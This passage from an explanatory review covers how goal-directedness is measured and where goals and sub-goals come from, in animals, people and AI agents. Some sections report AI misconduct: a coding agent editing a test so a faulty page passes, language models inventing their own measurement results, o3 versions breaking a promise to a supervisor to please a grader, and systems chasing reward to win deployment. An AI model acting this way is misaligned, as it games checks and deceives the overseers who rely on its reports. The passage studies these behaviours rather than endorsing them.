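| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
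| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The triangle that took a longer route than it needed to still counts as an agent, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and a system following simple rules would rarely reach it. A system can therefore count as an agent under this method even if it performs poorly.

The odds depend on what is on the lists. A triangle that followed the walls was classified as a device, and Orseau and colleagues take this to show that a simple rule explains its path better than "it wants to avoid walls", but avoiding walls was not one of the four goals they gave their agents. Another triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. It was classified as a device if agents had to keep the same goal throughout, and as an agent if they could change it. The random triangle was probably neither an agent nor a device, and was classified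 as a device only because the agent explanation fitted even worse.

Expanding the list of devices to include every possible computer program creates a different problem, because some of those programs will themselves plan routes to balloons. There is then always a "device" that makes the same predictions as the agent description, so the agent description can fit the behaviour better only by a limited margin, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to programs that take a long time to run.

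This distinction also differs slightly from the psychologists'. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that can play well by reacting only to the current position, without looking ahead. Orseau and colleagues still think it is natural to describe the network as an agent, because "it wants to win" is much simpler than a list of its internal settings. A psychologist might classify the same network's play as habit.

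### How much a goal helps with prediction

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), a measure of how far a particular goal explains a system's behaviour. Suppose a mouse at a junction can tell whether there is cheese on the left or the right, and each is equally likely. MEG then measures how much better we can predict which way the mouse goes by assuming that it is after the cheese than by tossing a coin.

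1. The observer assigns numbers to the outcomes, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. The observer works out how a mouse with this goal would behave at every level of success. For each level, the prediction is the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that it contains no further assumptions. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness.) At a single junction, this gives the noisily rational rule, with a different rationality parameter $\beta$ for each level.
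3. The observer picks the $\beta$ that best fits what the mouse does.
4. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to the mouse's actual choices, minus the same figure for random guessing.

With $n$ options, the formula for a single decision is

$$\text{MEG} = \max_{\beta} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\beta(a \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right],$$

where $a$ is the action the mouse takes, $s$ is the situation it sees, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over what the mouse really does. For a series of decisions, one adds up the differences.

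If the mouse goes to the cheese 90 per cent of the time, the best $\beta$ is about 1.10, which predicts that split. The average logarithm, to base 2, is $0.9 \log_2 0.9 + 0.1 \log_2 0.1$, or about −0.47. For a coin toss it is −1, so the mouse scores 0.53 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, the most possible with two options, and one that goes there half the time scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their scores are in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). In their example, a mouse that finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits.

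Because the observer can choose any $\beta$, the score is the same whether cheese is worth 1 or 2. $\beta$ can also be negative, so a mouse that *avoids* the cheese 90 per cent of the time scores 0.53 bits too. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is no accident, and note that one could give such a score a minus sign.

A mouse that habitually turns left and finds the cheese half the time correctly scores 0 on MEG. But if the cheese is always on the left, the same mouse scores 1 bit. The score depends on the situations in which it is measured, and MEG can't distinguish a habit from a goal if both lead to the same actions in all of those situations. Rats trained with 100 rewards and rats trained with 500 could have had the same score during training, and the difference between them appeared only after the reward was devalued.

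The observer also has to choose what the goal could be about. If the goal is unknown, the observer can test many candidates and take the highest score, but the test becomes trivial if the candidates include the system's own actions. The mouse with the habit, for example, would get a perfect score for the goal of turning left. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues think it would be uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces.

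### Trying and being able

Low scores on MEG can come from lack of ability. Imagine a mouse with a blocked nose, which can tell the right side only 60 per cent of the time and always follows its nose. An observer who knows only where the cheese was and where the mouse went would give it 0.03 bits, although it is doing all it can. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how fully a system uses the abilities it has:

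$$\text{GD} = \frac{R - R_0}{R_c - R_0}.$$

Here $R$ is the system's average performance, $R_0$ is what it would achieve by acting at random, and $R_c$ is what it would achieve by fully using its abilities. For the mouse with the blocked nose, these are 60, 50 and 60 per cent, so it scores 1. A mouse with a perfect nose that also finds the cheese only 60 per cent of the time scores 10 divided by 50, or 0.2.

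$R_c$ is difficult to find. Everitt and colleagues found it by dividing tasks into parts and testing each part separately. In one task, a language model had to choose two blocks from a set of three, four or five and build the tallest possible tower. It could measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement was off by about 10 per cent. In a separate test, the model only had to find the height of one block. The researchers recorded its errors in this test and used them to simulate which tower it would have built if it had measured every block as accurately. That gave them $R_c$, which they compared with the towers the model actually built.

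In a second task, the model was given the heights and had to work out how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, it also had to build the towers, while one action in five went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined all of this with measuring the blocks. In March and April 2025, the researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each one 30 times for every combination of task and number of blocks.

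Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. The best two, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, came so close to doing so that the researchers couldn't be sure they fell short. The shortfall was clearest when the models had to measure blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a worse tower than it could have.

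High ability did not guarantee a high score. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, and this order mostly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed well below its ability.

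The models may have done worse for reasons other than a lack of effort. One possible reason is the length of the conversation, but when the researchers took the Gemini models through the parts one at a time within a single conversation, they generally did better than on the undivided task. The models might also have failed to see how the parts fitted together, though their written reasoning nearly always showed the right approach. A third possibility is harder to exclude. Developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly, in which case a model that stops measuring is pursuing another goal, which GD doesn't capture because it measures only commitment to the goal in the prompt.

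The score can also be too high. If a model is careless in the separate tests as well, the researchers will underestimate its abilities. A model that was equally careless in every test would score 1. The method assumes that short tasks need less commitment than long ones.

These results are for models from early 2025 and exclude *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Everitt and colleagues tested some, but the models kept making up the results of their own measurements. The method can be applied to newer models, but the 2025 scores are a poor guide to their performance.

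### Is there an objective score?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. One of its examples is a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. Nothing the mouse does can get it cheese, so searching looks the same as wandering about. MacDermott and colleagues proved that MEG is always 0 when a system can't affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in that maze, so a score of 0 doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal.

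Rajcic and Søgaard are right, but this is a problem only if MEG is supposed to detect goals wherever they exist. MacDermott and colleagues present it as a measure of evidence, and say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. An empty maze provides no evidence either way, and Everitt and colleagues' formula is undefined there because it divides 0 by 0. Putting cheese in the maze solves this, and Rajcic and Søgaard say that problems of this kind are easy to fix.

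They put more weight on how finely we describe a goal. A mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it may want to eat it now or have it for later. Any goal can be narrowed by adding a condition, and the same behaviour may fit both the broader and the narrower goal. An observer can often tell two such goals apart by finding a situation in which they lead to different actions. Adams and Dickinson did this by making one group of rats averse to the food they had earned by pressing a lever, and a control group averse to the free food. The first group pressed less than the control group, which suggests that the rats had been pressing for that particular food and not just for something to eat.

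But an observer can't test every possible condition, and MEG can favour the wrong description. MacDermott and colleagues computed the best behaviour for reaching a target area in a small grid, then repeated this with larger and larger areas. The score for "reach the target area" fell as the area became easier to reach by accident. The system always went to the nearest squares of the area, so "reach those squares" predicted its path better than the goal the researchers had used, and the score for this narrower goal stayed high. Starting the system nearer to other squares in the area would probably expose the mistake, but only an observer who had thought of both goals would know to try it.

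In Rajcic and Søgaard's last case, two mice smell the same cheese and choose their moves at the same time. If they are competing, each one's best move depends on what the other will do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing, or may just have a poor sense of smell. Models of such situations exist, but the computation needed to solve them grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. One way around this is to measure one mouse at a time and treat the other as part of its surroundings. This works while the second mouse responds in a stable way, but fails if it learns during the measurement. The objection is about how much computation is needed, and a best move can exist even when nobody can compute it, as in most chess positions.

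Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a system fits the observer's model, not a property of the system alone. This seems correct for all three measures. Orseau and colleagues call their own definition of agency relative, and MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables. The scores are still not a matter of opinion, because two observers who agree on the candidate goals and the situations should get the same number, and either of them could turn out to be wrong. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and we still measure it objectively. However, physicists know how to convert a speed from one frame to another, and nobody has a similar rule for scores based on different candidate goals. Saying that a model has "a goal-directedness of 0.8" is therefore close to meaningless without specifying the goal, the alternatives and the test.

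An interpretationist can accept all this, since on that view a goal is whatever best explains the behaviour, and explanations can be better or worse. Rajcic and Søgaard still accept the measures as tools for suitable settings, but would rather study agents in realistic simulations, where researchers can look for features such as persistence without first deciding what the agents want. Such simulations would be less narrow than mazes and blocks, but the observer would still have to make choices, because a researcher can't say that an agent persists without saying what it is persisting at.

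## Where a system's goals come from

An observer can test a system only for goals that somebody has thought of. One way to find candidates is to ask how the system could have acquired a goal. A person sets a thermostat's goal by turning a dial. Animals learn many of their goals. People also accept goals from others and invent new ones. A language-model agent gets goals from its instructions, in addition to any it acquired in training.

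### Set points and feedback

The simplest mechanism is *negative feedback*, in which a system detects how far it is from a target state, its *set point*, and acts to reduce the difference. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) used this idea to explain purpose in both animals and machines. Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device did not succeed, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of feedback.

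"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) gives the example of a torpedo that seeks its target, using feedback to correct its course whenever it strays. A clock is just as orderly, but its hands aren't moving towards a final position. Some purposeful acts, such as a snake's strike at a frog, are too quick to correct along the way. Others need prediction as well as feedback. A cat chasing a mouse, for example, runs towards where the mouse will be.

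Feedback also keeps the human body near 37°C. A person who gets too cold shivers whether or not she wants to, so it is more accurate to say that her body has this goal than that she does. She may also put on a coat because she wants to be warm. Levine describes active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats such a goal as a prediction the creature works to make true. The creature expects to be at 37°C, finds the cold surprising, and puts on a coat.

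A system can have a set point and still fail to reach it. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient tries to drink a glass of water, the hand overshoots with each correction, swinging more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. Levine points out that a thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater responds to a cold room by making it colder, because nothing in the thermostat represents which action has which effect.

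Yin argues in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* that organisms are collections of feedback systems that control what they perceive. If so, an observer can look for set points by disturbing one quantity at a time and checking whether the system counteracts the change. This method works for temperature, but it doesn't explain how a mouse comes to care about the sound of a bag of cheese.

### Goals learned from reward

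Animals come to pursue new things by learning what leads to reward. The standard account says that they learn from *prediction errors*, the differences between the reward they get and the reward they expected. If $V$ is the reward that an animal expects after a signal, and $r$ is the reward that arrives, then

$$V_{\text{new}} = V + \alpha (r - V),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how fast the animal learns. Suppose a tone always comes before a drop of juice worth 1, the animal expects nothing at first, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. After one trial it expects 0.5, after two 0.75 and after three 0.875. The error shrinks each time, and once the animal fully expects the juice, it has nothing more to learn from getting it.

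In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz recorded from monkeys' dopamine neurons, which release a chemical messenger involved in learning and movement. At first the neurons fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. After the monkeys learned that a signal preceded the juice, the neurons fired at the signal instead, and if the juice failed to come, their firing dropped when it was due. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed in 1997 that the neurons broadcast a prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. This helps explain how a signal that predicts reward can become a goal that an animal will work to produce.

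Besides its role in learning, dopamine seems to motivate animals to pursue things. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson found that rats with almost no dopamine still made the facial movements that go with liking a sweet taste, although such rats do not seek out food. An animal can apparently enjoy something without pursuing it, so signs of pleasure are not enough to identify a goal.

### Adopting a goal and sticking to it

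People can take on a goal as soon as someone suggests it. In the 1970s, Gary Latham and James Baldes studied drivers who were loading logging trucks to about 60 per cent of the legal weight. When they gave the drivers a specific target of 94 per cent, the loads rose to around 90 per cent and stayed there for months.

Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reviewed 35 years of goal-setting research in 2002. People with specific, difficult goals did better than people told to do their best, by 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations across meta-analyses. At that effect size, the average person with a specific, difficult goal does better than about 66 to 79 per cent of the other group. Locke and Latham attribute the difference to "do your best" letting people count almost any result as success.

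Hard goals help only people who are committed to them, and commitment depends on how much the goal matters to them and whether they think they can reach it. When a manager assigns a goal and gives a reason for it, the goal works about as well as one the workers helped to choose, so a goal set by someone else can guide behaviour as strongly as a person's own.

Many people fail to act on goals they sincerely hold. Peter Gollwitzer's remedy, the *if-then plan*, ties an action to a situation, as in "If I have finished breakfast, then I will start the report." Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of such plans in 2006 and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. In one study, Gollwitzer and Veronika Brandstätter asked students to write a report on how they had spent Christmas Eve, within 48 hours of it. About three quarters of those who had decided when and where to write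 did so, compared with about a third of the rest. All the students had agreed to write the report, so an observer who judged only by results would have wrongly concluded that most of the second group never had the goal.

### Agents that set their own goals

Nobody has to suggest a goal to a child with a pile of blocks. AI researchers use the word *autotelic* for artificial agents that also choose their own goals. A typical agent of this kind repeats five steps:

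1. It picks a goal from a list, or makes up a new one.
2. It tries to reach the goal for a limited time.
3. It checks whether it succeeded, using a test that comes with the goal.
4. It learns from the attempt and records the result.
5. It compares its recent success at each goal with its earlier success, and becomes more likely to pick goals where the rate has changed most.

The change in the last step is called *learning progress*. Suppose a robot has four goals and has tried each 40 times. Four times in five, it picks a goal with probability proportional to that goal's learning progress, and otherwise it picks one at random.

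| Goal | Successes in first 20 tries | Successes in last 20 tries | Chance of picking it next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a block | 19 | 19 | 5% |
| Stack two blocks | 4 | 10 | 65% |
| Throw a ball into a bin | 8 | 10 | 25% |
| Touch the ceiling | 0 | 0 | 5% |

The robot mostly practises stacking blocks, because it has already mastered picking them up and is making no progress at reaching the ceiling. When it stops improving at stacking, it will move on. If it later gets worse at picking up blocks, its performance at that task will be changing again, so it will go back to practising it. An observer who watched it for an hour might conclude that it wanted to build towers, when its more lasting aim was to improve.

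The goals in such systems are usually simple, such as moving an object to a position, whereas people's goals are stranger. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, mention Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space at a particular grocery store. To study how people invent goals, they put participants in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and asked each to invent a single-player game with a scoring system. They collected 98 games and translated them by hand into short computer programs. Each program reads a record of what a player did and returns a score, so it provides the test that an autotelic agent needs in step 3.

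*Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning* (Davidson and Gureckis, 2024) argues that describing every goal as maximising future reward seems insufficient for agents that set their own tasks. One of its example goals is to throw a ball so that it bounces off a wall and returns to the thrower. The player holds the ball at both the start and the end, so no single snapshot of the room could show whether the throw succeeded. A program that scores the throw has to check that the ball left the player's hands, flew, touched the wall and came back, in that order. Describing the goal only as earning a point for each good throw would leave out this sequence, which defines a good throw.

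The participants built their games largely from shared parts. Of 126 structures in the programs, the five most common made up almost half of all uses, while 63 appeared only once. People proposed throwing balls and stacking blocks, but not stacking balls. Davidson and colleagues then wrote software that learned to tell the human games from randomly damaged versions of them, and used it to generate 2,000 new games. They asked 100 people to rate a selection of human and generated games without telling them which were which. Ratings for generated games of the same general type as a human game did not differ significantly from ratings for the human games. Raters found generated games of types that no participant had invented less human-like and harder to understand.

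Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how to write a program for a goal like doing well in school.

### Three layers in a language-model agent

Suppose a user tells a coding agent to fix a faulty login page, and the agent instead edits the test so that the faulty page passes. Whether the edit served the agent's goal depends on which of three things "goal" refers to.

The *training objective* is what the developers' software scored while adjusting the network, for example the number of tests passed plus a rating from another model. The *dispositions* are the tendencies that training left in the network, such as getting tests to pass by any means. The *task* is what the prompt asks for, here a working login page. Editing the test fails the task but might have scored well on the training objective, and the disposition best explains it.

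*Two notions of a goal*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that if an agent's training stops before it goes into use, the agent keeps acting but the training objective no longer shapes it. People, by contrast, keep learning while they act.

The task can come from another AI agent, as it did in the Hugging Face attack. In a more routine case, the coding system in *Delegent* (Lin, 2026), a large model stays in charge and hands jobs such as running tests to a small model. Chen (2026), in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, notes that such systems usually fix a helper's goal when they create the helper, and presents one in which helpers can ask for changes to their set-up as they work. To learn why a helper is searching a particular file, an observer may have to read what another agent told it.

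### Does a trained system want its reward?

Levine warns that a system trained by reinforcement learning often does not want reward, even though it is trained to get as much reward as possible.

The argument starts from the premise that reward strengthens whatever in a network led to the rewarded action. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. If a circuit for spotting and grabbing rubbish produced that action, each press makes the robot more inclined to grab rubbish. The presses strengthen a desire for the trainer to press the button only if the robot already has that desire and acts on it. A robot that wants a clean floor even has a reason not to press the button itself, because doing so would train it to press buttons and the floor would stay dirty.

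Training selects for systems that get high reward, but those systems need not want reward. It selects just as strongly for systems that want something that always accompanies reward, as the corner did in the cheese maze. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet most people do not try to have as many children as possible. A system might still want its reward signal, however. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to stimulate parts of their own brains.

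The main reply is that language models, unlike the robot, are trained on text about rewards and graders (the automated processes that score a model's output) before reinforcement learning starts. They may therefore already have thoughts about what a grader will score highly, which reinforcement learning can strengthen. Such thoughts are also useful in almost every task. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that a collection of narrow habits does badly in unfamiliar training tasks, where a system that works out what will score well can still succeed. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is a simple goal, and that a system with this goal needs no extra reasoning about why scoring well would serve some other end.

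Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model that had no safety training and were saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained another copy on documents that swapped the two preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by using it.

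| Version of the model | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Late in training, what the model believed about the grader had far more influence on whether it kept its word than it had earlier. In tests of coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks, the grader's influence also grew on average, while the relative influence of users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed much less. The later versions had therefore probably not just become more responsive to everyone's wishes. The grader's influence grew less in some kinds of coding task, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested.

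These results are good evidence that training can make a model care about what its grader rewards. They don't show whether the model cares because it wants approval or because doing so serves another goal, such as avoiding changes to itself. They are also compatible with the original argument, which is only that being shaped by reward isn't enough to show that a system wants reward.

### What a goal's origin tells an observer

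Knowing where a goal came from helps an observer decide what to test and what would change the goal. If it came from a dial or a prompt, changing that should change the behaviour. If it came from reward, the candidate goals include whatever occurred alongside reward during training, and the observer can try to separate them.

Knowing how a system was trained is not enough to identify its goals. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes three systems that could score equally well in the same training: one that wants reward, one that wants something else in the long run and earns reward so that its developers will deploy it, and one with a patchwork of motives that together produce the right behaviour. A follow-up essay, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, warns that such systems may act very differently once in use, and notes that the model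 leaves out reflection, through which a system might revise its aims.

The origin of a goal does not show why a system still has it. Someone may take up running to lose weight, reach the weight she wanted and keep running because she has come to enjoy it. An observer who knew only why she started would wrongly predict that she would stop.

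## Sub-goals and how they are found

If a woman runs only to lose weight, running is a sub-goal for her. An observer who sees her set out every morning can't tell whether she runs to lose weight or because she loves running. Sub-goals are easiest to study in artificial agents, because their designers can define exactly what a sub-goal is.

AI researchers usually do this with *options*. An option is a stretch of behaviour with three parts:

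- an *initiation set*, the states in which the behaviour may start
- a policy, which gives the action in each state while the behaviour lasts
- a *termination function*, which gives the chance of stopping in each state

For example, a simulated mouse might be in a maze with two rooms joined by a doorway. Its option "go to the doorway" can start anywhere in the left room, moves the mouse towards the doorway, and ends when the mouse gets there. A higher-level policy chooses among options and single moves.

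Some options, such as "wander about for ten steps", have no sub-goal. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) calls an option with its own objective a *subgoal option*. The objective is often an internal reward, such as 1 for reaching the doorway and 0 otherwise, which is separate from the reward for the whole task.

### What sub-goals buy and what they cost

Sub-goals greatly reduce the computation needed for planning. If the mouse has three possible moves at each step and the cheese is 12 steps away, there are $3^{12}$, or 531,441, possible sequences of moves. If it knows it must pass through a doorway after six steps, it can plan each half separately and check only $2 \times 3^6$, or 1,458.

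Sub-goals also help with exploration and learning. A mouse that moves at random will spend most of its time in the left room, while one that can go straight to the doorway can explore the right room instead. When it finds cheese, it can credit one decision, "go to the doorway", rather than dozens of separate steps. Going to the doorway remains useful if the cheese later moves elsewhere in the right room.

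A bad choice of sub-goals can be worse than none. In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014) simulated agents that had to learn the way across a set of connected rooms. Compared with agents that had no ready-made routines, those with routines for reaching the doorways learned the shortest path much faster, while those with routines for reaching the corners learned it much more slowly.

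Even good sub-goals can rule out the best behaviour. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot with a fixed skill for opening doors, which fails when a door sticks and needs a push and a jiggle. Finding sub-goals also often takes more time and computation than solving a single task directly, so it is worthwhile mainly when an agent will face many related tasks.

There is also a cost to finishing what one has started. After an unlucky slip, a different sub-goal may become the better choice while the agent is still pursuing the old one. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, calculated this cost exactly for a small grid world. The figures are the average number of steps the agent needs:

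| | Must finish each sub-goal | May switch at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Choices optimised for finishing | 12 | 11 |
| Choices optimised for switching | 14 | 8 |

Letting the agent switch sub-goals midway saves only one step unless it also learns to take switching into account when choosing sub-goals. Liu and Jing still recommend that agents finish their sub-goals while collecting experience, because this takes them to places they would seldom reach otherwise.

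Programs that learn when to end an option often end it after a single move, which defeats the purpose of having options. *Enhancing Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning through Change Point Detection in Time Series* (Arumugam, Fan and Liu, 2025) describes a common remedy, a *deliberation cost*. The agent receives a small penalty whenever it ends an option, so it switches only when the alternative is better by at least that amount.

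### How programs find sub-goals

**Bottlenecks.** A doorway is a good sub-goal because many routes pass through it. Suppose each of the two rooms has five states, and the mouse can move between any two states in the same room in one step. The doorway touches one state in each room. We can count how many of the shortest paths between the 45 pairs of room states pass through each state.

| State | Pairs whose shortest path passes through it |
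|---|---|
| The doorway | 25 |
| Each of the two states beside the doorway | 20 |
| Each of the other eight states | 0 |

The doorway scores 25 because there are five possible starting points in one room and five destinations in the other. A state beside the doorway scores 20 because paths that start or end there don't count as passing through it. This measure is called *betweenness*. In general, for a state $v$,

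$$b(v) = \sum_{s,t} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}},$$

where $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths between $s$ and $t$, and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those that pass through $v$.

The count treats all journeys as equally likely. If the cheese were always in the room where the mouse starts, the doorway would be useless as a sub-goal despite its high score. Researchers can correct for this by giving more weight to journeys that earn more reward. Another method compares successful attempts with failed ones and picks states that appear mainly in the successes, but the agent must solve the task several times before it has any sub-goals. Most bottleneck methods also need a map of every state, which is impractical in large environments.

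**Spectral methods** also start from the connections between states, but they find directions of travel instead of single places. The program writes the connections as a matrix called the *graph Laplacian*. In its simplest form, the matrix has each state's number of neighbours on the diagonal, −1 for each pair of neighbours, and 0 everywhere else. The program computes the matrix's eigenvectors, each of which assigns a number to every state. The eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue changes as gradually as possible between neighbouring states without being constant.

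For the two rooms, with the numbers scaled so that the largest is 1, it gives −1 to the four inner states on the left, −0.83 to the state beside the doorway, 0 to the doorway, 0.83 to the state on the other side, and 1 to the four inner states on the right. An option can then reward each move by how much it raises this number. A mouse following this option from the far left gains 0.17, 0.83, 0.83 and 0.17, and stops when no move would raise the number further. It therefore goes through the doorway into the other room, while a bottleneck option would stop at the doorway.

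These options help an agent explore because they carry it between distant parts of its environment. Klissarov and colleagues report that neural networks can now approximate the eigenvectors without a full map, which has made the method usable in video games and three-dimensional navigation.

**Hindsight relabelling.** An agent can also learn from outcomes it reaches by accident. In 2017 Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI illustrated this with a program that had to turn a row of 0s and 1s into a target pattern by flipping one bit at a time. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so the program almost never hits the target by luck and gets no reward to learn from. The researchers stored each failed attempt a second time, as though the pattern the program ended up with had been the target. With this relabelling the program could handle 50 bits, while ordinary learning failed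 with more than 13.

In a program with two levels, relabelling can also train the level that sets sub-goals. If the upper level chose the doorway and the lower level ended up in a corner, the program also records the attempt as if the upper level had chosen the corner. This is a good way to learn what the lower level can do, but an observer who used it to attribute goals would mistake the place where a lost mouse ended up for the place it wanted to reach.

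**Relevant features.** Many methods define a sub-goal as a complete state and make the agent reproduce all of it. In *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026) contrast this with learning to ride a bicycle, where someone who has just managed to balance will try to repeat her speed and balance, but not the weather or the colour of her T-shirt.

Their agent looks for moments when its surroundings suddenly become more novel, and compares the new image with less novel ones from the same attempt. In one version, it replaces one feature of the new image at a time with its counterpart from a less novel image and measures how much the novelty drops. The features that make a large difference define the sub-goal, and the agent ignores the rest. In three games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which players must collect keys to open doors, the agent did better than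 agents without options and than a version that tried to match the whole image. An observer can use the same kind of test to find out how narrow a goal is, by changing one feature of the apparent goal and seeing whether the system still pursues it.

**Proposals from a language model.** People have written a great deal about how to do everyday tasks, so a language model can often suggest sensible steps before an agent has any experience, but it may suggest steps that the agent can't carry out. In 2022 Michael Ahn and colleagues at Google dealt with this by multiplying the probability that the language model gives to each of a robot's skills as the next step by the robot's estimated chance of carrying out that skill from where it is.

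Suppose someone has spilled a drink, and the language model gives 0.3 to "find a sponge" and 0.6 to "pick up the sponge". If no sponge is in reach, the robot's chance of success might be 0.9 for finding one and 0.05 for picking one up. Multiplying the two numbers for each action gives 0.27 for finding and 0.03 for picking up, so the robot looks for a sponge first.

A language model can also write the reward function for a sub-goal as computer code, or judge which of two situations is closer to the goal. Another advantage of sub-goals in words is that people can read them. Klissarov and colleagues point out that "reach the stairs" is much easier to follow than a list of forces on a robot's joints. But language models have the most information about tasks that people often describe, and would help little in an unlabelled maze.

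### How people choose sub-goals

People seem to look for bottlenecks too. In Solway and colleagues' first experiment, 40 people learned the layout of a town with ten locations without seeing a map. They spent 40 to 55 minutes viewing one location at a time and picking out its three neighbours. They then chose a place for a bus stop that they would be able to reach from anywhere in town while making deliveries. A single link joined the town's two halves, and participants chose the two locations at its ends 4.4 times as often as the others, after adjusting for chance. Every location had three neighbours and came up equally often in training, so nothing else made those two stand out.

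The question about the bus stop may have prompted people to look for a central place. Two further experiments avoided this by asking only about routes. In one, ten people listed the locations along a route in any order, and they tended to name the bottleneck first. In the other, 21 different people judged whether a given location lay on the shortest route, and they correctly answered yes faster when the location was the bottleneck.

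The last experiment used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Its positions fall into three regions, depending on which peg holds the largest disc. Some problems had two equally short solutions, one crossing between regions once and the other twice. Of 35 participants, 17 mostly chose the solution with one crossing and seven mostly chose the other.

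These results fit several theories, because almost any theory of sub-goals favours an obvious bottleneck. Solway and colleagues' own theory is that the best sub-goals are those that make the solutions to a whole set of tasks easiest to discover. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, propose instead that people weigh the quality of a plan against the effort of making it. Someone who rarely walks from work to the post office might go by way of a café she knows, even if it is slightly longer, because the route is easier to work out. On this theory, a set of sub-goals $Z$ has the value

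$$V(Z) = -\,\text{average of (steps taken + planning time)},$$

where the average is over all the journeys a person might have to make, using the best sequence of sub-goals for each. Planning time is the number of steps that a search algorithm needs to find the route. The predictions therefore depend on the algorithm. A sub-goal halfway along a route saves work for a systematic search, but makes more work for a search that wanders at random, since that search might have found the destination without passing through the sub-goal.

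Correa and colleagues tested the theories against each other on 30 networks of eight locations, many with no obvious bottleneck. They arranged the locations in a circle in random order, so that distances on the screen gave no clues. Participants practised getting from place to place and then said which location they would use as a sub-goal on each of ten journeys. They also chose one location they would like to be able to teleport to. Of the 952 people who finished, 806 had navigated well enough to be included in the analysis. The table shows how much better each theory predicted their answers than random guessing, and higher numbers mean better predictions.

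| Basis for prediction | Choice of sub-goal | Choice for teleporting |
|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | 5,598 | 307 |
| Planning cost, with the best-fitting search algorithm | 5,183 | 156 |
| Solway and colleagues' theory | 3,930 | 114 |
| How often the person had visited the location | 3,223 | 103 |

Betweenness did best, and its predictions are close to those of the planning-cost theory. Correa and colleagues suggest that people use something like betweenness as a shortcut for finding sub-goals that save effort. But computing betweenness exactly requires finding the shortest path between every pair of locations. The participants were surely not doing this, and nobody knows what they did instead. *Learning to Decompose* reports that neural networks develop similar preferences when they learn to find their way through such networks of locations, so the preference does not require deliberate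 calculation.

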